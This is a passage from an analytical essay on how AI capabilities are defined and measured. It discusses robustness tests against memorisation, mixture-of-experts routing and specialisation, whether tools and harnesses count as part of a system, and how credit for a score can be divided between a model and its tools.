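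Current models do far better on tests of this kind, but their scores still drop. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, came close to running both halves of Harding and Sharadin's test. They took 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition for university students. In some versions they only renamed the variables, so that a radius might become "monument" or a string of random letters, and the answer stayed the same. In others they changed the mathematical setting, and with it the answer, but kept the plan of the proof. Across 18 models, renaming lowered scores by at most 5.6 percentage points. Changing the setting lowered them more. OpenAI's o3 fell from 51.5% to 38.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78.4% to 63.5%. In a later check on a small sample, the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 56.6% to 32.9%.

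Some of that fall is probably due to added difficulty. A model that compared each pair of problems rated 487 of the 1,051 rewritten ones as harder than the originals. On the 537 it rated equally hard, the average drop was 3.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the most damaging kind of renaming. Single answers are also noisy. After renaming, the median model failed about 40% of the problems it had solved before, but its overall accuracy hardly changed, so it must also have solved many that it had missed. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't trying, and the tester needs repeated runs.

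A fall in accuracy on rewritten problems doesn't show whether a model had memorised the originals. It may be repeating the old answer, or it may be trying the new problem and making a mistake. To test this, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took 100 Wikipedia passages on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. They then asked nine models the same questions about both versions. On reasoning questions, all nine did worse where the replacements changed the right answer, by 6.5 to 8.1 points, but only three got significantly worse where the answer stayed the same. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.67% to 92.30% over all the questions.

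When models got a reasoning question about an invented passage wrong, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. So familiar material helps these models, but they are mostly not reciting memorised answers. They are like Kevin if he were a little better with vases from a workshop he knows and still good with the others.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested for memorisation more directly by showing models only the answer choices from medical exam questions and asking them to reconstruct the questions. The strongest models managed this for about one question in four, although they may have inferred some questions from unusual choices. Their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memory doesn't account for the scores. However, when the researchers asked the questions without answer choices, the models' average accuracy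 fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Whether removing the choices is a relevant change depends on the capability being claimed. It matters little to the claim that a model can pass a multiple-choice exam, but a lot to the claim that it can make a diagnosis unaided.

Even rewording a problem affects its difficulty more than the addition example suggests. *RePro* (2026) compares models on mathematics problems and on rewritten versions with verified answers. Many models did worse on the rewritten versions, one small model by as much as 21 points on the easiest problems, but some did better, often because the new wording was clearer. Testers can't assume that a changed problem is as hard as the original just because it has the same answer.

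### Where the inside of the system comes in

The perturbation test doesn't refer to architecture, so a tester can apply it to a dense network, a team of models or a model with a calculator. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, did roughly this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 school mathematics problems, changing the names and numbers. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% when the model reasoned in words, from 97.2% to 95.5% when it wrote a program to get the answer, and from 96.4% to 95.0% when it wrote and ran code step by step. The three methods did not differ to a statistically significant degree in how answers changed. By this test, the model was solving the problems in all three cases.

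Harding and Sharadin concede that the test has limits. It can't separate two abilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions, such as, in their example, real understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together. This does little to weaken the equivalence claim, since on a behavioural definition the two are one capability. For some tasks, such as translation, there may also be no irrelevant change to try, because almost any change of wording is relevant.

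More importantly, Harding and Sharadin concede that several explanations may fit the same behaviour, and that finding the best one "may require looking inside the model" and altering its internal states. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) combines the two approaches. It first finds school mathematics problems that a model solves but then fails when the characters' names or the format of the numbers change, and then examines the network's internals for the cause. Since Harding and Sharadin's definition refers to the best explanation, such findings could in principle change their verdict on whether a model has a capability, even if the model's answers stayed the same. In that respect, their definition is less behavioural than their test. Someone who wants a purely behavioural definition could keep the test, count every input the system might meet as relevant, and use internal evidence only to predict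 the system's answers.

McCoy and colleagues' four models illustrate how useful evidence about architecture can be. One of them ignored word order, so we can predict without a test that it will give the same answer whether it is asked if "The judge called the lawyer" or "The lawyer called the judge" follows from a given sentence. BERT's architecture does take in word order, and BERT had done well on other tests of grammar. Neither fact gave reason to expect its score of 0% on the swapped sentences, which the researchers discovered by testing it.

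## Is a mixture of experts one system or many?

In current language models that use a mixture of experts, each expert is usually a small piece of a single layer. It can't read a question or write an answer by itself, and it is often hard to say what its job is. Despite the name, then, these models are usually unlike a team of specialist models. In such a team, one model might handle chemistry and another law, and the team's capability in chemistry would belong to one member.

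### How the router and the experts work

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a typical layer, a part called attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's list separately. A mixture of experts replaces that one feed-forward network with many, which are the experts, and adds a router. For each token, the layer then works as follows:

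1. The router computes a score for each expert from the token's list of numbers.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the largest weights.
4. It divides the weights it kept by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
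5. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose there are four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which add up to about 11.5. Dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer keeps the two largest weights and divides them by their sum, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. If the first expert's output has a 4 at some position in its list and the second expert's has an 8, the layer's output there is 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × 8, or about 5.1. The layer doesn't run the other two experts on this token.

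Some designs skip step 4 and use 0.64 and 0.24 unchanged. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, found no obvious difference in performance with or without it. They left the step out because some of their models used only one expert per token (k = 1). In those models, the step would give the expert a weight of 1 whatever its score, so training could not improve the router.

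The router chooses again for every token in every layer. A question about chemistry therefore doesn't go to a chemistry expert, and its tokens may pass through most of the experts in the model. (Some systems do send a whole request to one of several complete models, and Gravara and colleagues call the component that does this a router too, but those are teams of models.)

Training adjusts the router and the experts together. If an expert happens to get more tokens early on, it improves faster, so the router picks it more often and the others hardly learn. Developers prevent this with load balancing. One method adds a penalty to the training objective. It multiplies the share of tokens each expert receives by the average weight the router gives that expert, then multiplies the sum of these products by the number of experts. With four experts and k = 1, the penalty is 1 if the tokens are evenly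 spread and 4 if one expert gets them all. *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026) describes another method, which adjusts a bias that counts towards an expert's selection. In a layer with eight experts, an even share is 12.5% of the tokens. After each training step, the bias falls by 0.02 for an expert that received more than this and rises by 0.02 for one that received less. Which expert handles a token therefore depends partly on what the token means and partly on how many tokens each expert has already received.

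### Total and active parameters

A mixture of experts has two sizes, total and active, because most experts are idle for any given token. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives the figures for one recent model. Each of its 23 mixture layers has 128 experts of about 10 million parameters each, plus a shared expert, twice as large, that processes every token. The experts hold 29.8 billion of the model's 31.7 billion parameters. But the router picks only six experts per layer in addition to the shared one, so about 1.8 billion of those parameters are used for any one token. Attention and other common parts bring the active total to 3.3 billion, about a tenth of the model. The total is 3.75 billion with the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, so published active counts aren't always comparable.

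The same calculation shows how much of a mixture is shared by its experts. Kimi K3 activates 1.8% of its experts for each token but 3.7% of its parameters, because every token also uses the shared parameters. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reports that Mixtral 8×7B, an influential early model from the French company Mistral AI, has 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active. The total is lower than the 56 billion suggested by the name, eight models of 7 billion each, because the experts share the rest of the network.

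The active count largely determines how much computation each token needs, while the total determines how much memory the model takes up. As *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out, all the experts have to stay in memory even though only a few are in use, because the next token may need different ones.

When describing what the model can do, it makes more sense to treat it as one system than to count each selection of experts as a separate system. There are about 5.4 billion ways to choose six experts from 128 in a single layer, and these selections overlap heavily and all depend on the same attention.

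### What a dense network could do instead

A large enough dense network could compute practically anything that a mixture of experts computes. One way is to run every expert on every token and multiply the outputs of the unchosen ones by zero. In the example with four experts, the weights would be 0.73, 0.27, 0 and 0, and the output would be identical. The network is now dense because every parameter takes part, but in the model with 128 experts per layer, the routed experts would need about 21 times as much computation.

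Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, prove a similar result for systems that blend the outputs of several modules. A single network with enough capacity can represent the whole blend, including the mixing weights. If a mixture keeps only the top k experts, however, its output can jump when the router switches from one expert to another. An ordinary dense network's output changes gradually, so the network can't copy the jump exactly, but it can come very close except where the router scores two experts almost equally.

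A mixture can also imitate a dense network. If all the experts are identical, adding 0.73 of one expert's output to 0.27 of another's gives the same output as a single expert. The two designs can therefore do the same things in principle, but they differ in the computing resources they need and in what they learn from training. Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiments showed that the difference in learning can matter a great deal.

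Whether a dense network or a mixture of experts does better depends on what the comparison holds equal. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a dense network and a standard mixture on the same 130 billion tokens, with 1 billion active parameters each. The mixture scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the dense network scored 33.0%. But the mixture had 14 billion parameters in total, so it needed far more memory.

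Li and colleagues made a stricter comparison by also holding total parameters equal. A mixture does less work per token than a dense network of the same total size, so it can train on more text with the same amount of computing. Among models of about 2 billion parameters, mixtures predicted text better than a dense network when between roughly 15% and 48% of their parameters were active, and did best at about 20%. The best mixture came close to a dense network trained with nearly twice the computing, but it used 4.6 times as much text as the dense network trained with the same amount of computing. To remove this advantage, the researchers trained mixtures by making repeated passes over the smaller amount of text, and the mixtures still predicted text better than dense networks.

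The mixtures' exam results are less clear. A 7-billion-parameter mixture trained on repeated text got only 24.6% on MMLU, about what guessing would give, although it did slightly better than the other models on a similar exam in Chinese. The same design got 32.9% on MMLU with fresh text, and a dense network with nearly twice the computing got 31.3%. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) also reports that mixtures overfit more to repeated data, which means they learn the particular examples at the expense of patterns that carry over to new ones. Results also depend on model size and training budget. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), mixtures with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense networks on a small training budget and better with 20 times as much data.

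Mixtures usually seem to give better results than dense networks for the same computing per token, provided there is enough memory and text, which is a good reason to build them. But if a mixture and a dense network are equally reliable at a task, this advantage is no reason to think they differ in their capability at it.

### What the experts specialise in

Early studies disagreed about whether experts specialise by subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) cites the 2024 Mixtral paper among those that found experts responding mainly to individual tokens and syntax. Other teams reported experts for broad fields such as biology or coding. Mixtral had only eight experts per layer. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), when a model has only a few large experts, they tend to relearn the same common abilities.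 Recent models have many more, smaller experts, which might therefore specialise more.

Experts do specialise, but mostly not by subject. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied two mixture-of-experts models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features, and for each expert they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would pick it. They then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. The features of an expert with a single subject would all fall into one group, while a random set of features would fall into about 16.6. The average was 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for the other model. A typical expert therefore seems to have a collection of small, mostly unrelated jobs.

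Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might lead one expert to handle unrelated jobs. Such jobs rarely come up at the same moment, so they interfere less when they share an expert. Load balancing may also contribute. If the model trains on only a few documents at a time, the balancing rule spreads each document's tokens, and so each subject's, across many experts.

Herbst and colleagues describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. This may be compatible with Lasy and colleagues' finding, because Herbst and colleagues labelled each expert from passages in which it was highly active. An expert with ten small tasks could therefore be labelled for only the most prominent one.

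Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that mixture-of-experts models rely mainly on a few experts whatever the subject. In three models, groups of two to five experts per layer received up to 70.5% of the router's weight across nine fields, from mathematics to law. When the researchers blocked one such group in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model often gave no answer.

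Both results should be treated with some caution. The researchers usually recorded the router's weights only at the last token of each question. Exam questions on different subjects may well end in the same words, which would make the routing look more uniform than it is. They also acknowledge that they didn't block randomly chosen experts for comparison, so we don't know how much of the damage was specific to these groups. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which studied a network of very small experts, found that when the same token appeared in different contexts, 86% of the experts it was sent to were different, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that routing ignores meaning.

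### Taking experts out

Watching the router gives some evidence about whether the experts do distinct jobs, but it takes an experiment to find out whether an engineer can remove them separately, as in a modular system. Wang, Bhagia and Min tested this on two mixtures with the same architecture, each with 128 experts per layer. They trained the first in the standard way. When they trained the second, which they call EMO, the router chose a pool of experts for each document, with the pool's size varying at random, and every token in the document had to use experts from that pool. Nobody labelled the documents by subject, but since a document is usually about one thing, experts that work on the same subject tended to end up in the same pools.

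The researchers then kept only the experts most relevant to a field, such as mathematics or health, and discarded the rest.

| | Standard mixture | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all experts | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| School mathematics problems, all experts | 13.9% | 12.0% |
| Loss after keeping a quarter of the experts | over 10 points | about 1 point |
| Loss after keeping an eighth of the experts | about 15 points | about 3 points |
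| What groups of tokens with similar routing have in common | word types, such as prepositions and proper names | subjects, such as health and US politics |

The two models have the same architecture and nearly the same scores with all their experts, but only EMO has modules that work well without the rest. So a buyer couldn't learn from an architecture diagram or an ordinary test which model can lose three quarters of its experts with little loss of performance. This doesn't count against the equivalence claim, which concerns the complete systems. A system with most of its experts missing is a different system and has to be tested separately.

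Developers can also build in the separation from the start. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a mixture for organisations that want to contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organisation starts from the same public model and trains one new expert on its own data, along with the part of the router that scores that expert, while the public expert and the attention stay frozen. The developers then put the experts side by side and stack the parts of the router to form the final model, without further training. The full version has 37 billion parameters and eight experts per layer, of which it uses four per token.

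FlexOlmo's experts are much closer to the specialists that the word "expert" suggests. Mathematical text goes mostly to the mathematics expert, although the public expert is also used heavily. On two mathematics tests, the public model averaged 8.2 and the full mixture averaged 48.5. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on unrelated tasks. It also removed everything the model had learned from the news data, because no other part was trained on that data.

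Even these experts aren't independent systems, because they depend on the public model's attention and have to learn to work with its expert. In a smaller version with four experts, leaving out this coordinated training reduced the average score from 46.7 to 38.8. With it and some extra training of the router on public data, this version scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture scored 51.5 with twice as much computing and all the data, but 46.3 with the same amount of computing, so the separation did little harm to performance when computing was equal.

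### Modules that training does or doesn't find

Mittal and colleagues investigated why modular systems so often fail to divide the work sensibly. They used artificial data in which the ideal division was known. In the simplest version, each example contains two numbers, a and b, and a label that says which of several rules applies. One rule might be 2a + b and another a − 3b. The researchers compared monolithic networks with modular systems that had one module for each rule.

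They measured two ways a modular system can go wrong. One is collapse, in which some modules do too little. A simple measure is 1 − Rp, where R is the number of modules and p is the share of the work done by the least used module. With four modules, this is 0 if each does a quarter of the work and 1 if one of them is never used. The other is poor specialisation. One of their measures of this is 0 if you can work out which rule applies from which module is active, and 1 if the active module gives no information about the rule. Two modules that each handle half the examples of every rule score 0 for collapse, the best possible result, and 1 for specialisation, the worst. Load balancing can therefore eliminate collapse without producing any specialisation.

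The researchers trained about 20,000 models on tasks with between 2 and 32 rules. Systems with the correct choice of module built in usually did best, especially with many rules. Systems that had to learn the choice usually beat monolithic networks, but often only by a small margin. They suffered from collapse and poor specialisation, and both got worse as the number of rules increased. With only a few rules, monolithic networks did about as well and sometimes better. These were small systems that blended all their modules and had no load balancing, so the results may not carry over to current mixtures. On the other hand, the data came from separate rules with one module for each, which is about as favourable to a modular design as data can be.

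Dense networks sometimes develop a division of labour that nobody built in. Bai and colleagues' transformer, for example, multiplies in two stages. The written working in its early training encouraged a step-by-step method, but nobody assigned the stages to particular layers. This is only one small network, and its layers were already separate parts.

Modules are harder to find within a layer of a large dense network. Herbst and colleagues tested whether they could detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, from the activity of a few neurons, the individual units of a feed-forward network. In mixtures, one neuron was often enough, while dense networks usually needed more. But mixtures had many more chances to do well, because the researchers used the best expert anywhere in the mixture for each concept. So a dense network may keep information about a concept in a fairly small group of neurons,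 although the same neurons often respond to other things too. Detecting a concept in some neurons also doesn't show that they do a separate job. To test that, researchers would have to switch the neurons off and see what else the network could no longer do, just as Wang, Bhagia and Min had to remove experts to find out which of their two mixtures was modular.

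## Does an ability that depends on a tool belong to the system?

An engineer can take a calculator away from a language model without retraining it, and measure how much its multiplication score drops. It is harder to decide whether the ability belongs to the system. If the calculator is part of the system, the system can multiply. If the calculator is part of the surroundings, the score with the calculator only describes how the model does in favourable conditions.

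### Where a language model ends

Harding and Sharadin define the system very narrowly. For them, a language model is a mathematical function completely determined by its architecture and parameters. It takes a list of tokens and returns one score for each token in its vocabulary. It can't read or write text by itself. A program called a tokenizer must first cut the text into tokens, and another procedure must turn the scores into probabilities and pick the next token. Harding and Sharadin treat both as background conditions, along with prompts, content filters and any outside program the model can use.

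Leaving out the tokenizer is less extreme than it may seem, because testers sometimes change it, even though developers train a network with one particular tokenizer. Harding and Sharadin cite a finding that a different way of splitting text significantly improved language models' results on a set of abstract puzzles.

They consider the boundary largely a convention, so they offer a rule for choosing it. If testers keep a feature the same in every evaluation of a model, it makes sense to treat that feature as part of the model. They add that a sufficiently complex program around a model, such as one that chains many calls to it, seems to create a new model. The table applies both ways of drawing the boundary to three common additions.

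| Addition | If the model is only the function | If whatever stays fixed is part of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Outside the model | Inside if every test includes it, outside if some tests leave it out |
| Search tool | Outside the model | Access to the tool may be inside, but the web pages keep changing and so stay outside |
| Stored notes | Outside the model | The program that saves notes may be inside, but the notes differ from task to task and so stay outside |

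The fixed-feature rule makes the model's boundary depend on what testers happen to do. Moonshot AI tested Kimi K3 on Humanity's Last Exam both with and without tools, so under the rule the tools are outside the model. If testers had always left the tools on, the same tools would count as part of it. This is odd, although it matters less if the boundary is only a convention.

A tighter boundary can also make a model seem more capable, by crediting it with whatever an attached tool would let it do. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model needs to succeed only under some set of background conditions. If these can include having a calculator, the bare function can multiply twelve-digit numbers. It even passes the test for trying, since the command it writes changes when the numbers change. Crediting it with this ability is a bit like saying that people can fly because they would be in the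 air if they were on a plane. A tester can avoid this problem by stating in advance which conditions count.

We can say in ordinary English that an ability depends on a tool. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do using the model. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that couldn't create it alone. Similarly, "this model can multiply twelve-digit numbers using a calculator" is clear and true whether or not the calculator counts as part of the system.

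### Otto's notebook

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can be part of someone's mind. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too.

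Clark and Chalmers argue from parity that if we would readily count a process as thinking inside the head, we should also count it as thinking outside the head. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so in their view Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers thought that only some of the things a person uses become part of that person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because it is constantly available, he can find things in it easily, and he automatically trusts what it contains. They also considered requiring that he had consciously accepted the information earlier, but they were less sure about this.

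A calculator that comes with every copy of an AI product, and whose results the model always accepts, meets these conditions fairly well, but one that a single customer connects for an afternoon isn't constantly available. A search tool may always be available, but a model shouldn't trust every web page it finds. The closest match to Otto's notebook is a file that a model writes for itself and reads at the start of every task.

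Clark and Chalmers's trust condition doesn't suit capability very well. Suppose a model checks each result from its calculator against a rough estimate and reruns the calculation if they disagree. This should make the system more reliable at multiplication, but under the trust condition it would weaken the case for counting the calculator as part of the system. Trust matters to Clark and Chalmers because they want to know what Otto believes, and someone testing a system's capability doesn't need to know what the system believes.

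The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply, in "The Bounds of Cognition" (2001) and later work, that a connection to a mind doesn't make something part of the mind. A pencil doesn't do arithmetic just because a mathematician is using it. They also point out that notebooks work very differently from human memory. For example, people remember the first and last items on a list best, while a notebook keeps them all equally well. Ink marks also have meaning only because people give it to them, whereas Adams and Aizawa think thoughts have meaning of their own. A defender of Clark and Chalmers can answer that an alien might remember things without the quirks of human memory, but the point about meaning is harder to answer.

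This dispute matters less for capability than it may seem. Adams and Aizawa deny only that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, so they can agree that he can find the museum with it but not without it. Under the equivalence claim, Otto with his notebook and Inga without one are equally capable of finding the museum if they get there equally reliably. But availability matters in practice, because Otto is more likely to lose his notebook than Inga is to lose her memory.

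### Trott's change of vocabulary

Some of the confusion comes from using one name for several systems. In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, Trott suggests the second term for a large language model (LLM) combined with other programs. If such a combination does something impressive, saying that "LLMs can do" it is at best incomplete. A school choosing an AI arithmetic tutor needs to know whether a model got its good results with a calculator, because the version it buys may not include one.

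The difference also matters to scientists who want to know whether language alone is enough to learn how to work out what other people believe. If a model trained only on text can do this, that is evidence that language is enough. If it succeeds only with a separate memory program, the evidence is much weaker.

Trott's term doesn't define where the larger system ends. If a model can search the web, the whole web might count as part of the system. Trott suggests looking at a particular piece of behaviour and including whatever contributed to it, which would be the model, its calls to other programs and at least the web pages it opened. This works well for explaining one answer but less well for defining capability, because the system would have different parts for every question on a test. It seems better to include the search tool in the system and treat the state of the web as a condition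 of the test.

### Capability contortions

Some researchers think tools can hide a lack of ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its tests are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and was developed from more than a century of test results. The tests cover ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

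| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory (holding and changing information in mind) | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage (learning new things and keeping them) | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recalling knowledge fluently and accurately) | 4% | 4% |
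| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only these two models in August 2026. The 57% is therefore weak evidence about current systems, but the zero for memory storage is a useful test case for whether a tool counts as part of the system.

Many AI products seem to remember things because their developers put material such as an entire codebase into the model's context, or let the model search records of earlier conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues call these techniques "capability contortions", which use a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. In their view, long contexts make up for the lack of memory storage, and search makes up for unreliable recall. They say long contexts are inefficient and eventually fail on tasks that need days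 or weeks of accumulated information. They also think retrieving facts from a database is no substitute for a memory that keeps growing with experience.

They may be right about how well these methods work. But if a system with notes starts to fail after three weeks, a three-week test will show it, so there is no need to rule out notes beforehand. If the system passes, including on details nobody told it to save, it is hard to see what it still can't do. High cost is a good reason to want a better design, but it isn't a reason to deny the capability.

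It is also unclear why some workarounds count as contortions and others don't. Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, in which the model can write out its reasoning before it answers. This arguably uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic, much as a long context makes up for poor memory. They also suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters, but such a module would be a separate part too. They therefore need to distinguish storing experience in parameters from storing it as text, rather than one network from several parts.

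Testing a mind with some parts switched off also assumes that the tester knows which parts belong to the mind. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the intelligent creatures on one planet are packs of wolf-like animals that exchange thoughts by sound, and a single animal is about as clever as a wolf. Someone who tested the animals separately would wrongly conclude that the planet had no intelligent creatures.

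Still, there is a good reason to test without tools. A doctor checking whether Otto's memory is getting worse will take away his notebook during the test, while a social worker assessing whether he can live alone should let him keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues have an aim closer to the doctor's, because they want to identify the weak parts of current AI, and a zero for memory storage helps them do that. A product built on GPT-5 may still be able to remember a customer's address.

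### One exam with and without tools

Developers often publish results with and without tools for Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions. R&D World (2026) collected the developers' own figures for the first four models in the table, and Vellum, a software company, reported Anthropic's figures for the last two.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
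| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |

Every model did better with tools, and the weaker ones mostly gained more, so the range of scores narrowed from 19.5 points to 12.8. One plausible reason is that a model that knows more has fewer questions left on which a search would help. Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview without tools but lost to it with tools by 0.2 points, or about five questions, which may well be chance.

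*Humanity’s Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview, lists web search, fetching web pages, running code and calling other tools from within code under "with tools". The model could also work through up to 3 million tokens, and the harness condensed its context every 50,000. This last feature isn't a tool in the ordinary sense. The total gain of 7.9 points doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

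The testers also had to decide what the search tool was allowed to find. They blocked websites known to discuss the exam, and another Claude model checked every transcript for answers that seemed to have come from such sources. The testers marked an answer wrong if they confirmed that it had come from one. The rule is sensible because a system that finds the answer key is like the Kevin who has memorised the labels on the vases. But blocking websites means that the exam measures research with a restricted web, and that the testers partly chose the limits of the search tool.

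Larger reversals than the one between the two Mythos models are possible. In an invented example, model A scores 40 alone and 70 with tools, while model B scores 55 alone and 60 with the same tools. Which model is more capable depends on whether the tools are available. Someone who needs a model on a laptop with no internet connection should choose B, and someone who can provide the tools should choose A.

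The example also shows that using tools well is partly an ability of the model, so it is wrong to say that "the tool did the work". With the same tools, A gains 30 points and B only 5. A may be better at noticing when it needs help, writing search queries or spotting bad results, though it may also just have had more room to improve. A test without tools can't measure how well a model uses them.

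A product may even contain a second model. According to R&D World, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same parameters, but Fable 5 has a safety classifier that can pass a request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are therefore different products but one model on Harding and Sharadin's tight definition. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that Opus 4.8 handled about 8% of its tasks, mostly scientific questions. Fable 5 still came first in the company's overall index, with a score of 64.9. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked much lower when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately.

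A customer needs the score for the pair if they want to know what the product will do, but a researcher studying what the newer network can do should measure that network separately and, as Harding and Sharadin recommend, leave out the refusals.

### How much the harness matters

The harness can change a score greatly even if it adds no calculator or search engine. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of simple puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and goals by experimenting. Its score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had scored 99.9%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports both that score and a score of 62.7% for the same model in a different harness.

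ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for all companies' models, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The harness that produced the 99.9% score uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how much such features matter. With the official harness, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead of deleting parts of it, Sol's score on the public games rose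 from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the contrast. Sol scored only 38.3% with similar harness features, so a good harness isn't enough. On the standard harness, OpenAI reports 7.8% for Sol, compared with Astra's 62.7%. If those scores are comparable, the newer model added about 55 points and the better harness then added 37 more.

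The harness's effect on Astra's score depends on how much reasoning effort the user selects. At low effort, ARC Prize recorded 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the other, a difference of 80.5 points. At maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, a difference of 35.9 points. More effort helped a great deal with the standard harness, where the model kept losing its earlier reasoning, and hardly at all with the other. Any figure for the harness's effect therefore needs to specify the model's settings. On some tests the harness makes almost no difference. Kimi K3's scores on coding tests, for example, differed by less than a point between two harnesses.

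ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the company's own harness shows what a model can do with the features it was designed to use. ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which seems a fair requirement. But this harness may not give the fairer comparison with people, because a person playing the games can remember what they were thinking a minute ago without having to choose which thoughts to write down.

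### Dividing the credit

Dividing the score between a model and its tools doesn't settle the matter, because the score can be divided in more than one way. In the invented example, model A scored 40 alone and 70 with tools. One could credit the model with 40 points and the tools with 30. But the tools score nothing without a model to use them, so one could also credit the model with all 70.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a compromise between these answers. It imagines the parts joining one at a time, and averages what each part adds over every possible order. For A and its tools, taken together as one part, there are two orders:

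- If the model joins first, it adds 40 and the tools then add 30.
- If the tools join first, they add 0 and the model then adds 70.

The model's share is (40 + 70) / 2 = 55, and the tools' share is (30 + 0) / 2 = 15. The method is attractive because the shares always add up to the total score, two parts that contribute in the same way get equal shares, and a part that never changes the score gets nothing.

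The model scores 40 alone, so its share of 55 isn't a score it would get on any test. The tools' share of 15 doesn't measure how good the tools are either, because it depends on which model uses them. Model B scored 55 alone and 60 with the same tools, so its share is 57.5 and the tools' share is 2.5.

The split also depends on what one counts as a part. Suppose we list A's harness separately. The model produces no answers without a program to run it, so every combination that lacks either the model or the harness scores 0. The model and harness score 40 together, and all three parts score 70. Averaging over the six possible orders now gives 30 for the model, 30 for the harness and 10 for the tools. The model's share has fallen from 55 to 30, although the system and its answers have not changed.

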